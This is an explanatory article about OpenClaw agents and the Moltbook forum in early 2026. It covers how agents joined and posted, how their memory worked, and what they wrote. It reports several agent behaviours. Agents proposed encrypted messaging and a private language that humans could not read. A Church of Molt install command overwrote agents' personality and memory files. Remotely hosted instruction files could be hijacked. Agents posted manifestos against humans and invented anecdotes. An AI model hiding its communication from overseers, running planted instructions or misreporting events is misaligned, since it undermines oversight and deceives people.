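# OpenClaw agents talking to one another on Moltbook in early 2026

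## What did the Wall Street Journal report, and what are OpenClaw and Moltbook?

Moltbook is an internet forum, laid out like Reddit and intended for AI agents, which are programs that can write posts and take other actions without a person approving each step. The American entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in late January 2026. Most of the agents that joined ran on OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that people install on their own computers as a personal assistant. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw. People could read the forum but could not post through its pages.

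In early February the Wall Street Journal covered OpenClaw and Moltbook together, under the headline "The World's First Viral AI Assistant Has Arrived, and Things Are Getting Weird". The Journal reported that the assistants had "started talking to one another" on Moltbook. They had apparently founded a religion, the Church of Molt, and the forum also contained a proposal for a language that humans could not understand. The Journal reported 1.6 million registered agents and half a million comments on the forum, but cautioned that people were probably behind many of the posts. One listing dates the story 4 February and the Dow Jones wire copy is dated 5 February, most likely because the wire ran it a day later.

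The paper then covered the forum in its audio programmes. On 6 February, in WSJ's *The AI Assistants Are Talking To Each Other*, the reporter Angel Au-Yeung explained how the forum got started. She returned on 9 February for a full episode of the paper's podcast The Journal, titled *AI Bots Have Social Media Now. It Got Weird Fast*. The episode's description mentions the lobster religion, talk of overthrowing human overlords, and the question of how much of that "is just humans messing around".

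A registered agent is an account that may never post. Science News Explores' *Bots have their own social network, and it's worrying experts* reported that over 2.6 million bots had joined, but most were just lurking. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* traced the religion to one person's agent, which also built a website for it. Someone reading the forum could hardly be more certain about the people behind the posts than the Journal's "probably". *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), a study of 61 days of Moltbook data, warns that an outsider cannot tell whether a given account is autonomous, directed by a person or simply operated by one, because the site does not check.

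### Language models, agents and owners

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. A basic chatbot lets a person type messages to a language model. The model answers each message, then does nothing until the person types again.

An agent joins the same kind of model to software that can act. The software gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model writes a next step, such as a command to open a web page. The software runs the command and returns the result, which the model uses to write another step. This repeats until the task is finished or the agent gets stuck. The Journal's example was an agent that tried to book a restaurant table online, failed, and then telephoned the restaurant. A chatbot using the same model could have suggested a phone call but could not have made one.

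OpenClaw lets an existing AI model run commands and handle files. In Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard stressed that it is not a new model, and described it as adding hands to an existing model that serves as its "brain". When he installed the program, it prompted him for a name, a personality and a "vibe". He chose "Cy", "AI assistant" and "sharp and efficient", picked Anthropic's model Claude as the brain (ChatGPT was another option), and connected Cy to WhatsApp and Telegram. Later he forwarded it some voice memos and asked for transcripts. Cy downloaded and installed transcription software, transcribed the memos and saved the text to a document on his desktop. He also told Cy to set up whatever it needed to make phone calls and to call him when it was ready, and his phone rang as he was finishing the article.

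An agent's owner is the person who installs, configures and pays for it. Each owner runs a separate copy of OpenClaw on a laptop, a rented server or a Mac mini left on day and night, which was a popular choice that winter. Each copy has its own name and personality settings, and keeps its own memory in text files that it consults as it works. The underlying models vary far less. Platformer noted that Claude powered many of the agents on Moltbook, so two accounts with different names and owners could easily be the same model using different notes.

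Before Moltbook, an OpenClaw agent usually talked with its owner through an ordinary chat app. Moltbook gave the agents a shared forum where they could read one another's posts and reply. This is what "talking to one another" literally means, and it doesn't by itself show whether an agent's reply was influenced by the post it answered.

### From Clawdbot to OpenClaw

Steinberger had earlier founded PSPDFKit, a company that makes software for handling PDF files, and by his own account had put 13 years into it. OpenClaw began in November 2025 as a weekend project. It passed messages between WhatsApp and a language model running commands on his computer, and on the OpenClaw blog he gives its first name as "WhatsApp Relay". Béchard quotes the question Steinberger said he had set out to answer: "Why don't I have an agent that can look over my agents?"

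The early version of OpenClaw ran on macOS, took instructions over WhatsApp, and had no plugin system, add-on marketplace or support for multiple users, according to *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a classification of AI agents and uses OpenClaw as its case study. The program drew modest attention for two months.

By then the project's name was Clawdbot, and its lobster character was Clawd, a pun on "Claude" and "claw". Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected on trademark grounds. On 27 January 2026, after a 5 a.m. brainstorm with users on the chat service Discord, Steinberger changed the name to Moltbot, because lobsters molt to grow. According to the project's history in the OpenClaw documentation, bots grabbed a handle on X within seconds of the renaming, and whoever held it posted a cryptocurrency wallet address. In the rush, Steinberger also renamed his personal account on GitHub,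 the site where developers share code, and lost the old name to squatters within minutes.

Nobody forced the second change. Moltbot, Steinberger wrote, "never quite rolled off the tongue", and on 30 January the program became OpenClaw, this time after trademark searches. (*ASTELD* gives 29 January. The documentation has the team gathering at 4 a.m. Greenwich time on the 30th, which was still the evening of the 29th in the United States, so both dates may be right.)

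*ASTELD* also dates the program's fame to this last renaming, when it was gaining 710 stars an hour on GitHub (a star is roughly a bookmark). That seems too late. When Steinberger announced the new name, he already reported more than 100,000 stars and two million visitors in a single week, and Béchard writes that Clawdbot was gaining stars quickly when Anthropic complained. So OpenClaw was popular before Moltbook could have made it popular, and the forum opened to many people who had just installed an agent and were looking for something to do with it. Béchard admits that he had "no pressing needs for Cy" and called a friend to ask what to use it for.

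Steinberger joined OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in mid-February. In *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, Mijares Torres (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the move and said OpenClaw would live on in a foundation as an open-source project with OpenAI's support. Steinberger wrote on his site, steipete, that he could see OpenClaw becoming a huge company but that the prospect did not excite him. He wanted next to build an agent "that even my mum can use". OpenAI hired Steinberger and OpenClaw stayed open source, but some later accounts are less precise, such as *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), which describes OpenAI as "acquiring" him.

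### How an agent built Moltbook

Schlicht lived in a small town south of Los Angeles and ran Octane AI, a company that sells shopping assistants and product quizzes to online stores. He was an enthusiastic user of Steinberger's program. He bought a new Mac mini, installed the software and named his agent Clawd Clawderberg, after Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. He thought managing a to-do list and answering email was too small a job for it. Michigan Public (2026) quotes him as wanting a place where bots could spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind. Relaxing."

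According to Platformer, Schlicht explained to the agent his idea for a Reddit-like network where only agents could post directly, the two of them soon had a working prototype, and he released it. He has said publicly that the agent built the whole platform and that no human wrote any of the code, a claim that *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) repeats. Fortune (2026) instead reports that Schlicht and his agent coded the site together. The versions agree that the idea came from Schlicht, who has a company that sells AI agents, and not from a group of agents. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI's latest Pandora's box* that the agent followed Schlicht's instructions, and raises the possibility that the whole thing was guerrilla marketing.

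Moltbook is named after Moltbot, which was OpenClaw's name for three days. The forum kept its name after the program's changed, which is why early reports often call the agents posting there "Moltbots".

Moltbook is laid out like Reddit. Posts sit on topic boards called submolts, written with an m and a slash, as in m/general. Comments hang in threads below each post, and accounts can vote, follow one another and collect karma, a running score. Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* singled out m/blesstheirhearts, where agents share affectionate stories about their owners. Reddit users type their posts into a web page, whereas Moltbook agents read the site's instruction files and then send text through an API, a channel for programs to exchange data. A timer in OpenClaw can set this off with no one at the keyboard. The tagline read "Humans welcome to observe",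 and the web page had no box for people to type in, but nothing checked whether a program or a person had written the text sent through the API.

### From launch to sale

The events that the Journal's story belongs to fit into six weeks.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 January | Steinberger renames Clawdbot; it becomes Moltbot |
| 27 or 28 January | Schlicht launches Moltbook |
| 30 January | Moltbot becomes OpenClaw |
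| 31 January | Moltbook suffers a security breach |
| 2 February | Moltbook reports more than 1.5 million agent sign-ups |
| 4 or 5 February | The Wall Street Journal publishes its story |
| 9 February | The Journal's podcast devotes an episode to Moltbook |
| 15 February | Altman announces that Steinberger is joining OpenAI |
| 10 March | Meta buys Moltbook |

Sources differ by a day on Moltbook's launch date. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* gives 27 January, the day its data begin, as does *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), a study that tries to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early analysis of the network of accounts, gives 28 January. A New York Times report carried by The Star (2026) also gives that date, placing the launch on "Last Wednesday".

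The 28th seems the more likely launch date. Platformer reports that Schlicht only began work that Wednesday. The name also supports that date, because "Moltbot" did not exist until the early morning of the 27th, and a launch that day would mean Schlicht named, built and released the site within a day of the rebranding. That is possible with an agent writing the code, but it would have left little time. Time zones don't explain the earlier date either, since a launch in California on the 28th would fall on the 28th or 29th in Greenwich time.

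The timeline of the breach is also unclear. *The Moltbook Illusion* has the platform restarting on 3 February, which suggests it had been down since 31 January. But *Let There Be Claws* cites a post from 2 February with a dozen comments, so the forum must have been taking posts for at least part of that time. A day's difference didn't matter to the Journal's readers, but it matters for the studies that followed, because several count in hours or days from the launch. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* describes one early risk assessment based on just 72 hours of posts, where one day is a third of the data.

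## How does an OpenClaw agent come to post on Moltbook?

An OpenClaw agent starts posting on Moltbook after its owner tells it to join. A timer on the owner's computer then runs the agent periodically, so the owner doesn't need to be there after the first day. On each run, the agent can download a checklist from Moltbook, read some recent posts and write text for OpenClaw to send back.

### The parts of OpenClaw

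The Gateway is the part of OpenClaw that stays running in the background on the owner's machine. It keeps connections to WhatsApp, Telegram and other chat apps open, passes messages to the language model, and runs the commands the model writes. The model usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic and keeps nothing between calls, so each time the Gateway has to send it all the text it needs, which is called its context. When an agent writes a post, it can draw only on this context and on what the model learned in training.

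Much of the context comes from a folder of plain text files called the workspace. According to the OpenClaw documentation, SOUL.md describes the agent's personality and limits, AGENTS.md holds its working rules, USER.md describes the owner, IDENTITY.md gives the agent's name and emoji, and TOOLS.md has notes on local devices and programs. The Gateway copies these files into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any conversation. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026), which examined OpenClaw's source code, found that OpenClaw sends the text of SOUL.md with every call to the model. Owners can edit the files, and *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that agents can also change their own configuration.

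If an owner doesn't edit SOUL.md, the agent uses a default version, which *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* reproduces. It begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It encourages the agent to have opinions and to find things amusing or boring. It also advises the agent to be careful with anything public and to ask first when in doubt. Once the agent joins Moltbook, however, it gets a checklist that directs it to post. The checklist seems to easily outweigh the advice to be careful, since nine of the thirteen agents in that study used the default file, and they posted and commented all week.

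An OpenClaw agent learns a new task from a skill, which is a text file of instructions, sometimes with scripts attached. The model reads the file and then writes the commands it describes. Owners were already sharing thousands of skills when Moltbook opened. Moltbook also came as a skill, so nobody had to change OpenClaw's code to connect an agent to the forum.

The last part is the heartbeat. Every 30 minutes, unless the owner changes the setting, the Gateway sends the model a fixed message. In early January, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), the message told the agent to read a file named HEARTBEAT.md, consider outstanding tasks, and sometimes check up on "your human" during the day. The Gateway delivers this as a user message, in the same slot as something the owner has typed. The intended uses were chores: the example checklist in the OpenClaw documentation has the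 agent scan inboxes for anything urgent and write down what is blocking a task. If nothing needs doing, the agent replies with a set acknowledgement and the Gateway throws it away. (Later in 2026 the developers replaced the heartbeat with ordinary scheduled jobs, as OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains. What follows describes the winter and spring.)

### Joining the forum

The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, described the joining procedure on 30 January. He had not been brave enough to install OpenClaw, so he worked from the site and its instruction files. Moltbook's home page gave owners one sentence to send to their agents, telling them to read skill.md and follow the instructions. The rest goes like this:

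1. The agent downloads skill.md and runs the commands in it, which save four files from Moltbook's server to the owner's machine.
2. The agent registers an account with a name and, if the owner likes, a short description. Registration takes one request and no proof of identity, according to Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, a study of 40 days of Moltbook data from the University of Passau.
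3. Moltbook issues an API key, the secret code that lets the agent post, as Okta's *Agents run amok* explains. The agent attaches it to its requests from then on.
4. The agent passes a claim link to its owner, who posts a message on X from a template, along the lines of "I'm claiming my AI agent". Zerhoudi and colleagues also mention a check by email.
5. The agent adds a few lines about Moltbook to its HEARTBEAT.md.

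Claiming shows that somebody with an X account vouches for the Moltbook account, but not that a program writes the posts, since anyone who holds the API key can send text. It isn't clear how strictly Moltbook required a claim before posting. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, collected the profiles of all 20,894 agents that had posted by 2 February, and only 17,745 of them had a linked X account.

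Step 5 makes the agent come back. The added lines are instructions to check whether four hours have passed since its last visit and, if so, to fetch heartbeat.md from Moltbook, follow it, and note the time. This file is separate from the upper-case HEARTBEAT.md on the owner's machine. It sits on Moltbook's server, where Moltbook can rewrite it for every agent at once. Willison immediately pointed out the risk if someone hijacked the site.

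In launch week, an agent on default settings woke 48 times a day but visited Moltbook at most six times, because Moltbook set its own interval of four hours between visits. On 5 February Moltbook cut that interval to 30 minutes, so the same agent could visit up to 48 times a day without its owner doing anything. Zerhoudi and colleagues found the change by comparing archived copies of the instruction files.

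### One cycle, step by step

*Behavioral Determinants* has the most complete published example of a cycle. Researchers at Columbia University ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week in spring 2026. They woke the agents about every 20 minutes and put a checklist they had written directly into HEARTBEAT.md, whereas an ordinary agent first had to fetch its checklist from Moltbook. The cycle described below adds that step back.

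1. The timer fires, and the Gateway sends the model the heartbeat message.
2. The model writes a command to read HEARTBEAT.md. The Gateway runs it and adds the file's text to the context. The model finds the lines about Moltbook, sees that enough time has passed, and writes a command to fetch heartbeat.md.
3. The checklist arrives, and the model starts on it. In the Columbia version the agent first looks at its notifications and replies to comments on its own posts.
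4. Next it requests the feed. The Columbia agents asked for the 25 newest posts. Moltbook's server returns them as text, and the Gateway adds that text to the context too.
5. The checklist directs the agent to find three posts that interest it and comment on them. The model writes each comment inside a command that also names the post, and the Gateway sends it to Moltbook with the API key.
6. The agent upvotes what it "genuinely" finds interesting and follows agents it has upvoted several times. If it has something to say, it writes a post of its own.
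7. It saves the time of the visit in a small file and goes quiet until the timer fires again.

Each of the Columbia agents went through about 400 of these sessions. Their cycle involved more interaction with other agents than the one most agents ran in February. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that until about 1 March, Moltbook's own checklist had no step for answering replies to an agent's own posts or for upvoting, although skill.md contained general advice to vote.

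*Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that none of the configuration files requires an owner to state any preference about content. The model picks three posts out of 25, and unless the owner has said what counts as interesting, its choice depends on its training and whatever else is in the context.

Each post belongs to one submolt, and agents can create new submolts. Every example command for posting in Moltbook's instruction files used m/general. Other accounts can vote a post or comment up or down, which changes the author's karma. According to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (Wieczorek, 2026), each upvote adds one point and each downvote subtracts one. Votes can also move a post up the feed when the feed is ranked by score. The Columbia agents requested the newest posts, so votes didn't affect which posts their feed requests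 returned.

### What the agent has in view when it writes

By the time the model writes a comment, its context holds text from several hands.

| Text in the context | Who wrote it | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md and AGENTS.md | OpenClaw's developers by default, then the owner or the agent | Tone, opinions, length, caution |
| USER.md and stored notes | The owner and the agent | Topics, details about the owner |
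| Earlier messages in the same session | The owner and the agent | Topics, habits of speech |
| HEARTBEAT.md | The owner and the agent, with lines supplied by Moltbook | Whether and how often the agent visits |
| heartbeat.md | Moltbook | Which actions the agent takes, and in what order |
| Posts and comments | Other agents, or people using their accounts | What the agent replies to and picks up |

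The model's training affects all of this, so a different model given the same context will write a different comment. By default, no person approves the comment, so the table has no row for that step either.

*Behavioral Determinants* tried to measure how much some of these inputs matter by varying one at a time. With the same Gemini model and different SOUL.md files, one agent averaged 9 words per post or comment and another averaged 261. Changing only the model produced averages from 92 words (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 216 (Claude Opus 4.7). Changing the rules in AGENTS.md, together with the memory settings, made little difference, with averages from 66 to 93 words. The study concludes that personality matters most. That is probably right for these agents, but the researchers designed the personalities to be as different as possible and told the nine-word agent to speak rarely, so the result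 is weak evidence of how much a typical owner's SOUL.md shapes a typical post. The study also used only one agent per setting, so chance could account for some of the smaller gaps.

An owner can also influence an agent without using the configuration files, since the agent that visits Moltbook has usually also been doing everyday tasks for its owner. Luo and colleagues compared 10,659 agents with their owners' posts on X and found that agents resembled their own owners more than randomly chosen users, even where the owner had written no public description for the agent. The researchers attribute this to what the agent picks up in everyday use, but an owner who sometimes dictated posts would produce a similar resemblance.

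An agent's workspace files stay on its owner's machine, where neither Moltbook nor its readers can see them. A reader who comes across an agent musing about its own death can't tell whether the idea came from SOUL.md, a conversation with the owner, the post above it or the model's training.

### How much the agent remembers from one visit to the next

Published studies disagree about whether Moltbook agents retain context between wakings, which affects whether two agents could get to know each other. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that the agents have no persistent memory across sessions. *Behavioral Determinants* and Luo and colleagues both describe a session that continues from one waking to the next.

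OpenClaw's documentation mostly supports the second account. A session is one continuous conversation, and the Gateway stores its transcript on disk. The documentation of 13 January, two weeks before Moltbook opened, already describes the heartbeat as running in the agent's main session, the one the agent shares with its owner. By default, an agent waking at noon therefore still had its 11:30 visit in its context, along with whatever its owner had said in between. When a transcript grows longer than the model can take in (200,000 tokens, or pieces of words, for the Claude and Gemini models in the Columbia study), the Gateway summarizes the older part.

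Owners could turn this off. Later documentation describes a setting that gives each heartbeat a fresh session with no history. By the documentation's estimate, this cuts the text sent per heartbeat from about 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 5,000. Owners generally pay by the token, so some must have been tempted to use it. Sessions also expire, and heartbeats alone don't prevent that.

After that, only the files are left. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an account by a Northeastern University group that runs several such agents, puts it this way: "If it's not in a file, it didn't happen." The two kinds of memory file are MEMORY.md, which holds lasting facts and preferences, and dated logs of each day's events. According to OpenClaw's *Memory* (2026), the agent reads today's and yesterday's logs when a session starts. So even an agent whose sessions are always fresh has some persistent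 memory.

It may be close to true in practice, though. The only thing the Moltbook lines in HEARTBEAT.md tell the agent to record is the time of its last visit. An agent that argued with another account on Monday could still have the whole exchange in its context half an hour later, and only a summary by evening. By Thursday it might have nothing, unless it chose to write the argument down. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* also describes the memory files as optional and unlikely to hold a full browsing history.

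*Behavioral Determinants* tested memory directly, with confusing results. Among the agents told to check every action before taking it, the one without memory took part in 11 submolts and the one with memory in 4. The study suggests that an agent without memory forms no attachment to particular submolts. But among the agents free to act on their own judgement, the one without memory took part in 5 submolts and the one with memory in 8. Each condition had only one agent, so it's hard to conclude anything.

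OpenClaw loads MEMORY.md, which holds the agent's private notes, only in the private main session, not in group chats. The heartbeat also runs in the main session, so by default an agent could have those notes in its context while writing for a public forum.

### The puzzle

For its first four weeks, Moltbook had no test of whether a program had written a post. A new version of skill.md introduced one on 25 February. When an agent submits a post or comment, the server may reply with an arithmetic problem in scrambled text, and the submission stays hidden until the agent answers correctly. The problems usually involve lobsters. An example in *moltbook-verify*, a free program on PyPI for solving them, includes "tHe fIrSt cLaW iS tWeNtY tHrEe NeWtOnS". A second claw exerts five newtons, and the agent must multiply the two forces to get 115.00. The agent has five minutes to answer and must give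 two decimal places. Moltbook suspends the account after ten failures. An agent can also fail without noticing, and its log then contains a comment that nobody on the forum can see.

Moltbook needed a test that a language model can pass and a person can't, the reverse of an ordinary CAPTCHA. Scrambled arithmetic doesn't keep people out, because most can read the lobster problem in a few seconds and easily type an answer within five minutes. They can also paste it into any chatbot. *No Agent’s Land*, a study of hostile content on the forum, reports both workarounds and notes that people can therefore still post through the API.

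The puzzle may have blocked some agents while letting simple scripts through. The developers of *moltbook-verify* say that small language models, of the kind people run on their own computers, have trouble with the scrambled letters, and that agents using them had posts left pending. The developers have a reason to exaggerate, since they are promoting their own solver, but the claim is plausible. The solver uses no language model, only rules for cleaning up the text and picking out the numbers, and it passed about 70 percent of the time over more than 120 comments. A correct answer shows only that a person or program solved an arithmetic problem within five minutes.

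### What "autonomous" can mean here

Usually no person approves the post. The timer starts the cycle, the model writes the post, and the Gateway sends it, possibly while the owner is asleep. This is the clearest sense in which the agents on Moltbook were autonomous, and it sets them apart from chatbots.

The claim that agents post on their own initiative is narrower than it sounds. A person chose the model, accepted or rewrote the personality, told the agent to join, vouched for it on X and paid for each visit. Luo and colleagues treat posts as "self-initiated expression", with topic, tone and style left to the agent. That is fair for the topic, but the agent was working through a checklist from Moltbook that included posting. Zerhoudi and colleagues stress that agents got no reward for taking part. The instruction files contained the line "be the friend who shows up", and the researchers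 think agents took part because language models tend to act on the text in their context.

An agent could be autonomous in a stronger sense if it changed its own instructions. OpenClaw allows this, and the default SOUL.md includes a request to tell the owner about any edits to the file. The Columbia researchers blocked these edits to keep the personalities fixed during their test. The personality of Flux, an agent at Bau Lab, came out of a conversation with another agent, Ash, with no human setting it up. Flux still runs in and around a university lab whose members can switch it off, but it isn't quite accurate to say that its owner chose its personality.

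An owner can also message the agent and tell it to post about a particular subject, or give it the exact words to post. The agent sends the post with the same key and through the same channel, and it looks like any other post on the forum.

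## What did the agents write?

Agents on Moltbook wrote about their owners, their memory files, software faults, lobsters and whether they were conscious. Over the first six weeks, though, about two posts in five were one-line commands for creating units of a cryptocurrency. Nearly all the posts that became famous date from the first week.

The blogger Scott Alexander published a much-quoted early selection of posts, *Best Of Moltbook*, on Astral Codex Ten on 30 January. The most upvoted post at that point was an ordinary account of a coding task that had gone well. Other agents called it "Brilliant" and "solid work". The second most upvoted was a complaint in Chinese about context compression, the summarizing of long transcripts. The agent called it "embarrassing" to keep forgetting things and said it had registered a second Moltbook account after forgetting the first. It shared its tips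 for coping and asked for better ones. About half the replies were in Chinese and half in English, with one in Indonesian.

### Whether an agent experiences anything

The best-known post about consciousness came from an agent called Dominus, on the submolt Off My Chest. It was titled "I can't tell if I'm experiencing or simulating experiencing" and began "And it's driving me nuts." Dominus wrote that it had spent an hour reading human theories of consciousness. Specter's article *I Can't Tell If I'm Experiencing or Simulating Experiencing* (30 January 2026) reported 277 upvotes and more than 650 comments. The post may have had so few upvotes relative to comments because Moltbook's checklist had no step for upvoting at the time.

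Another agent, Pith, described moving from one language model to another. It found the new one, Kimi, "sharper, faster" and more literal. The first reply offered an Islamic perspective. It came from AI-Noon, an agent whose Indonesian-speaking owner uses it to remind his family to pray five times a day. Alexander wrote that Pith's account was probably "play and confabulation", but that he could never have confabulated anything so creative himself.

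Many agents made fun of posts about consciousness. A collection on the discussion site LessWrong, *a short list of moltbook shitposts*, reproduces several examples from the joke board m/shitposts as they stood around 31 January. One agent compared agents who wrote poetry about consciousness to "guys who bring a guitar to a party" (21 upvotes). An agent nursing its owner through gastroenteritis in a Mumbai hotel replied that the poets "have the luxury of not being needed for survival". Another agent ranked the forum's genres and put consciousness posts in the D tier, one tier above its own post.

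### The Church of Molt

The first post about the Church of Molt seems to date from 29 January, the forum's second day. The agent Memeothy founded the church and took the title of First Prophet. Memeothy's owner says it all happened "while I slept". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* (2026), the first 64 agents to join became the 64 Prophets, who could add verses to the scripture. They numbered the verses from zero, as programmers do.

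The Church's members called themselves Crustafarians. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) mentions five tenets and a guiding text, "The Book of Molt". The first two tenets, "Memory is Sacred" and "The Soul is Mutable", suit OpenClaw agents, whose memory and personality files are editable. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread between agents, reports that agents joined by running an installation command that overwrote their personality file, SOUL.md, and their memory with versions containing the Church's gospel.

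A recruiting post, "A Call to the 45 Spread the Clawspel", asked members of the Church to spread its message to chat servers, their owners' social networks and other agent communities. It advised them to look for agents asking about memory, identity or purpose, and called this "your opening". Most of the traffic about the Church came from one agent, but others kept posting after that agent stopped.

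The Church had a rival in Emergence, a vaguer faith about awakening to consciousness. TokhyAgent promoted it by asking the agents behind hundreds of posts to join. Memeothy proposed that the two religions might be facets of the same truth. After three days each had between dozens and hundreds of adherents, by Astral Codex Ten's estimate, while most other religions on the forum had only their founder.

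### "My human"

Agents usually called their owners "my human", and complaints about them were a genre. In the most upvoted post on m/shitposts, with 549 upvotes, an agent complained that it could do anything, but its owner was using it as an egg timer by asking it to set a five-minute timer. In another post, with 35 upvotes, an agent had summarized a 47-page PDF with headings and action items. The replies were about owners who then ask for something shorter, and one agent concluded that "we are all just very sophisticated ctrl+f replacements".

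Agents wrote more fondly about their owners on m/blesstheirhearts. An agent called Emma described helping its owner the previous year, but other agents doubted the story because OpenClaw was too new. Emma answered that the owner had described the episode on Reddit. Alexander found a Reddit comment about it from eight months earlier, which also gave the assistant's name as Emma. He couldn't explain how a later agent knew about the episode, unless the owner had suggested the post. On m/agentlegaladvice, some posts were openly adversarial towards owners.

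### Screenshots, private spaces and new languages

By the first weekend, people were sharing screenshots of Moltbook posts on X, and some agents wrote about it. One agent, eudaemon_0, posted "The humans are screenshotting us". The Common Reader's *Moltbook* describes the post as more relaxed than it looked on X, where it seemed like the start of a conspiracy. In it, the agent laughs at the suspicion, tells other agents to "Keep building" and adds that "The humans will catch up." But according to Platformer, other agents responded to the complaint about screenshots by proposing an "agent-only language for private communication".

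The same account, eudaemon_0, wrote the best-known call for private spaces. It proposed encrypted messaging between agents, with messages nobody could read without permission, "not the server, not even the humans". People on X reacted with alarm. The commentary *welcome to moltbook*, also on LessWrong, quotes one reader who wrote "it's over", as well as the agent's reply to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The reply said that the encryption was meant to keep out third parties and that the agent's owner "can read everything I write". This is hard to reconcile with "not even the humans", though the original proposal did allow agents to share their messages if they chose. eudaemon_0's owner had made the messaging app it recommended.

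Several agents proposed a language of their own. *welcome to moltbook* quotes one reaction on X, "We're COOKED". It also quotes a later X post reporting that the owner of one of these agents had not prompted the idea. The agent insisted that it was only looking for a more efficient language.

### Manifestos against humanity

Huamani, reporting for the Associated Press on 6 February, mentioned posts about "overthrowing" humans, and *The Moltbook Illusion* describes manifestos that declared humanity obsolete. Some of the hostile posts were mostly about being watched. One, "The Silicon Zoo", called Moltbook a "digital cage" whose visitors shared agents' struggles for amusement. TechRadar's list of the forum's creepiest posts, *we are ai agents we have no nerves no skin no breath*, includes a similar complaint: "The humans are curating our narrative for us." Others were jokes from the start,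 such as "ROAST THE HUMANS — Machine Only Comedy Night", which DW found on m/general.

The closest thing to a plan was a strike proposed by an agent called ClaudeAlliance, in which agents would switch to open-source models for 24 hours on 1 March. This would cost companies that sell access to proprietary models a day's business. By 2 February, two agents had offered to join. Most agents in these threads didn't want to think of themselves as workers, and one wrote a post called "Against The Labor Frame".

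An agent named Shellraiser declared itself king and received 316,416 upvotes, more than the number of agents on the forum. Astral Codex Ten attributed this to an owner who had found a way to inflate the count and had a cryptocurrency to sell. Agents on the forum often dismissed political posts. One made a bingo card of Moltbook clichés, and the square for manifestos about AI rights included the advice "Rate limits are not oppression."

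### Everyday posts

Willison had expected the posts about consciousness, which he called "science fiction slop", but he also found "a ton of genuinely useful information", especially on m/todayilearned. His main example was a post by an agent that could control its owner's Android phone from a remote server. The agent tested the connection by opening Google Maps, then scrolled through the owner's TikTok feed and found videos about airport crushes, Roblox drama and Texas skating crews. It warned that giving an AI control of someone's phone called for "a new kind of trust", and linked to a setup guide that Willison found really useful.

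In another post on the same theme, an agent reported that it couldn't explain how the PlayStation 2's disc protection worked. It wrote that it had the knowledge, but its output went wrong whenever it tried to write the explanation down. It suspected that only Claude Opus 4.5 was affected and invited others to test this in a fresh context. Willison guessed that the agent had run into one of Anthropic's content filters.

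Agents also had a submolt for reporting faults in Moltbook, and elsewhere they discussed rejected API keys and scheduled tasks that failed to run. They also joked about such problems. Under a comic post about the stages of a new agent's life (302 upvotes), AI-Noon described spending 45 minutes on a login failure caused by a missing "www." in an address. Another agent wrote that it had left itself a note not to change a schedule because the schedule was correct. It said that the next day it found the note suspiciously insistent and spent 20 minutes confirming that the schedule was correct.

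Agents also often described work they had done for their owners. An agent called Eve had built a system that monitored its owner's inbox for emails about business deals, and the owner, Tom, had replied "spot on". Tom later sent Eve to Moltbook with orders to make the other agents laugh, so Eve told them this story. The replies were encouraging, except for one in which an agent brought up the suffocating street trees of Minneapolis and linked to a website about them.

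These posts are not reliable records of real events. A user called N8 Programs found that their agent had posted about a conversation with "its human" that never took place, and guessed that 90 percent of the anecdotes on the forum were invented. Alexander also noticed an agent thanking another for a tip that had ended its habit of debating software architecture for weeks, though most OpenClaw agents were only a few weeks old at the time. The Android post is more credible because it came with a guide that readers could try.

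### What the topic studies found

*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the largest early study of what the agents wrote about. The researchers began with 122,438 posts made up to 4 February and kept the 106,136 that were in English and had titles longer than one word. A program converted each title into numbers that represent its meaning, then sorted similar titles into 150 groups. Two of the researchers read keywords and sample posts from each group and combined the groups into six themes.

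| Theme | Share of posts | Words from a post |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and consciousness | 30.87% | "check my own diary to find out who I am" |
| Code and infrastructure | 21.99% | "I just audited my cron jobs and found 7 of them" |
| Tokens and markets | 18.02% | "I want to be the first agent to pay my own server bills" |
| Greetings and community | 15.68% | "Hello from a Raspberry Pi 4" |
| Security | 8.04% | "If the platform forgets your name, do you still exist?" |
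| Help for owners | 5.40% | "to buy my human a girlfriend" |

(Cron jobs are scheduled tasks, and a Raspberry Pi is a small, cheap computer.)

The subject that filled the screenshots was also the most common one in the first week. The figure of 31 percent is less precise than it looks, because the themes overlap. The security post in the table is about identity, and in one of the code posts that Li and colleagues quote, an agent explains that memory is "who you are". A post by an agent that had started up without its notes could easily be counted under any of three themes, depending on its title.

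Angry posts were rare. An emotion classifier labelled 79.85 percent of the posts neutral, 15.87 percent happy and 1.59 percent angry. Most of the happy posts were greetings or offers of help. A calmly worded manifesto would count as neutral, so these figures show more about tone than about opinions. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a smaller collection, in which 248 of 3,050 posts were negative. "Agent", "model" and "failure" were among the most frequent words. Ting and colleagues see a high level of self-awareness in this vocabulary, but agents reporting on their work would use the same words.

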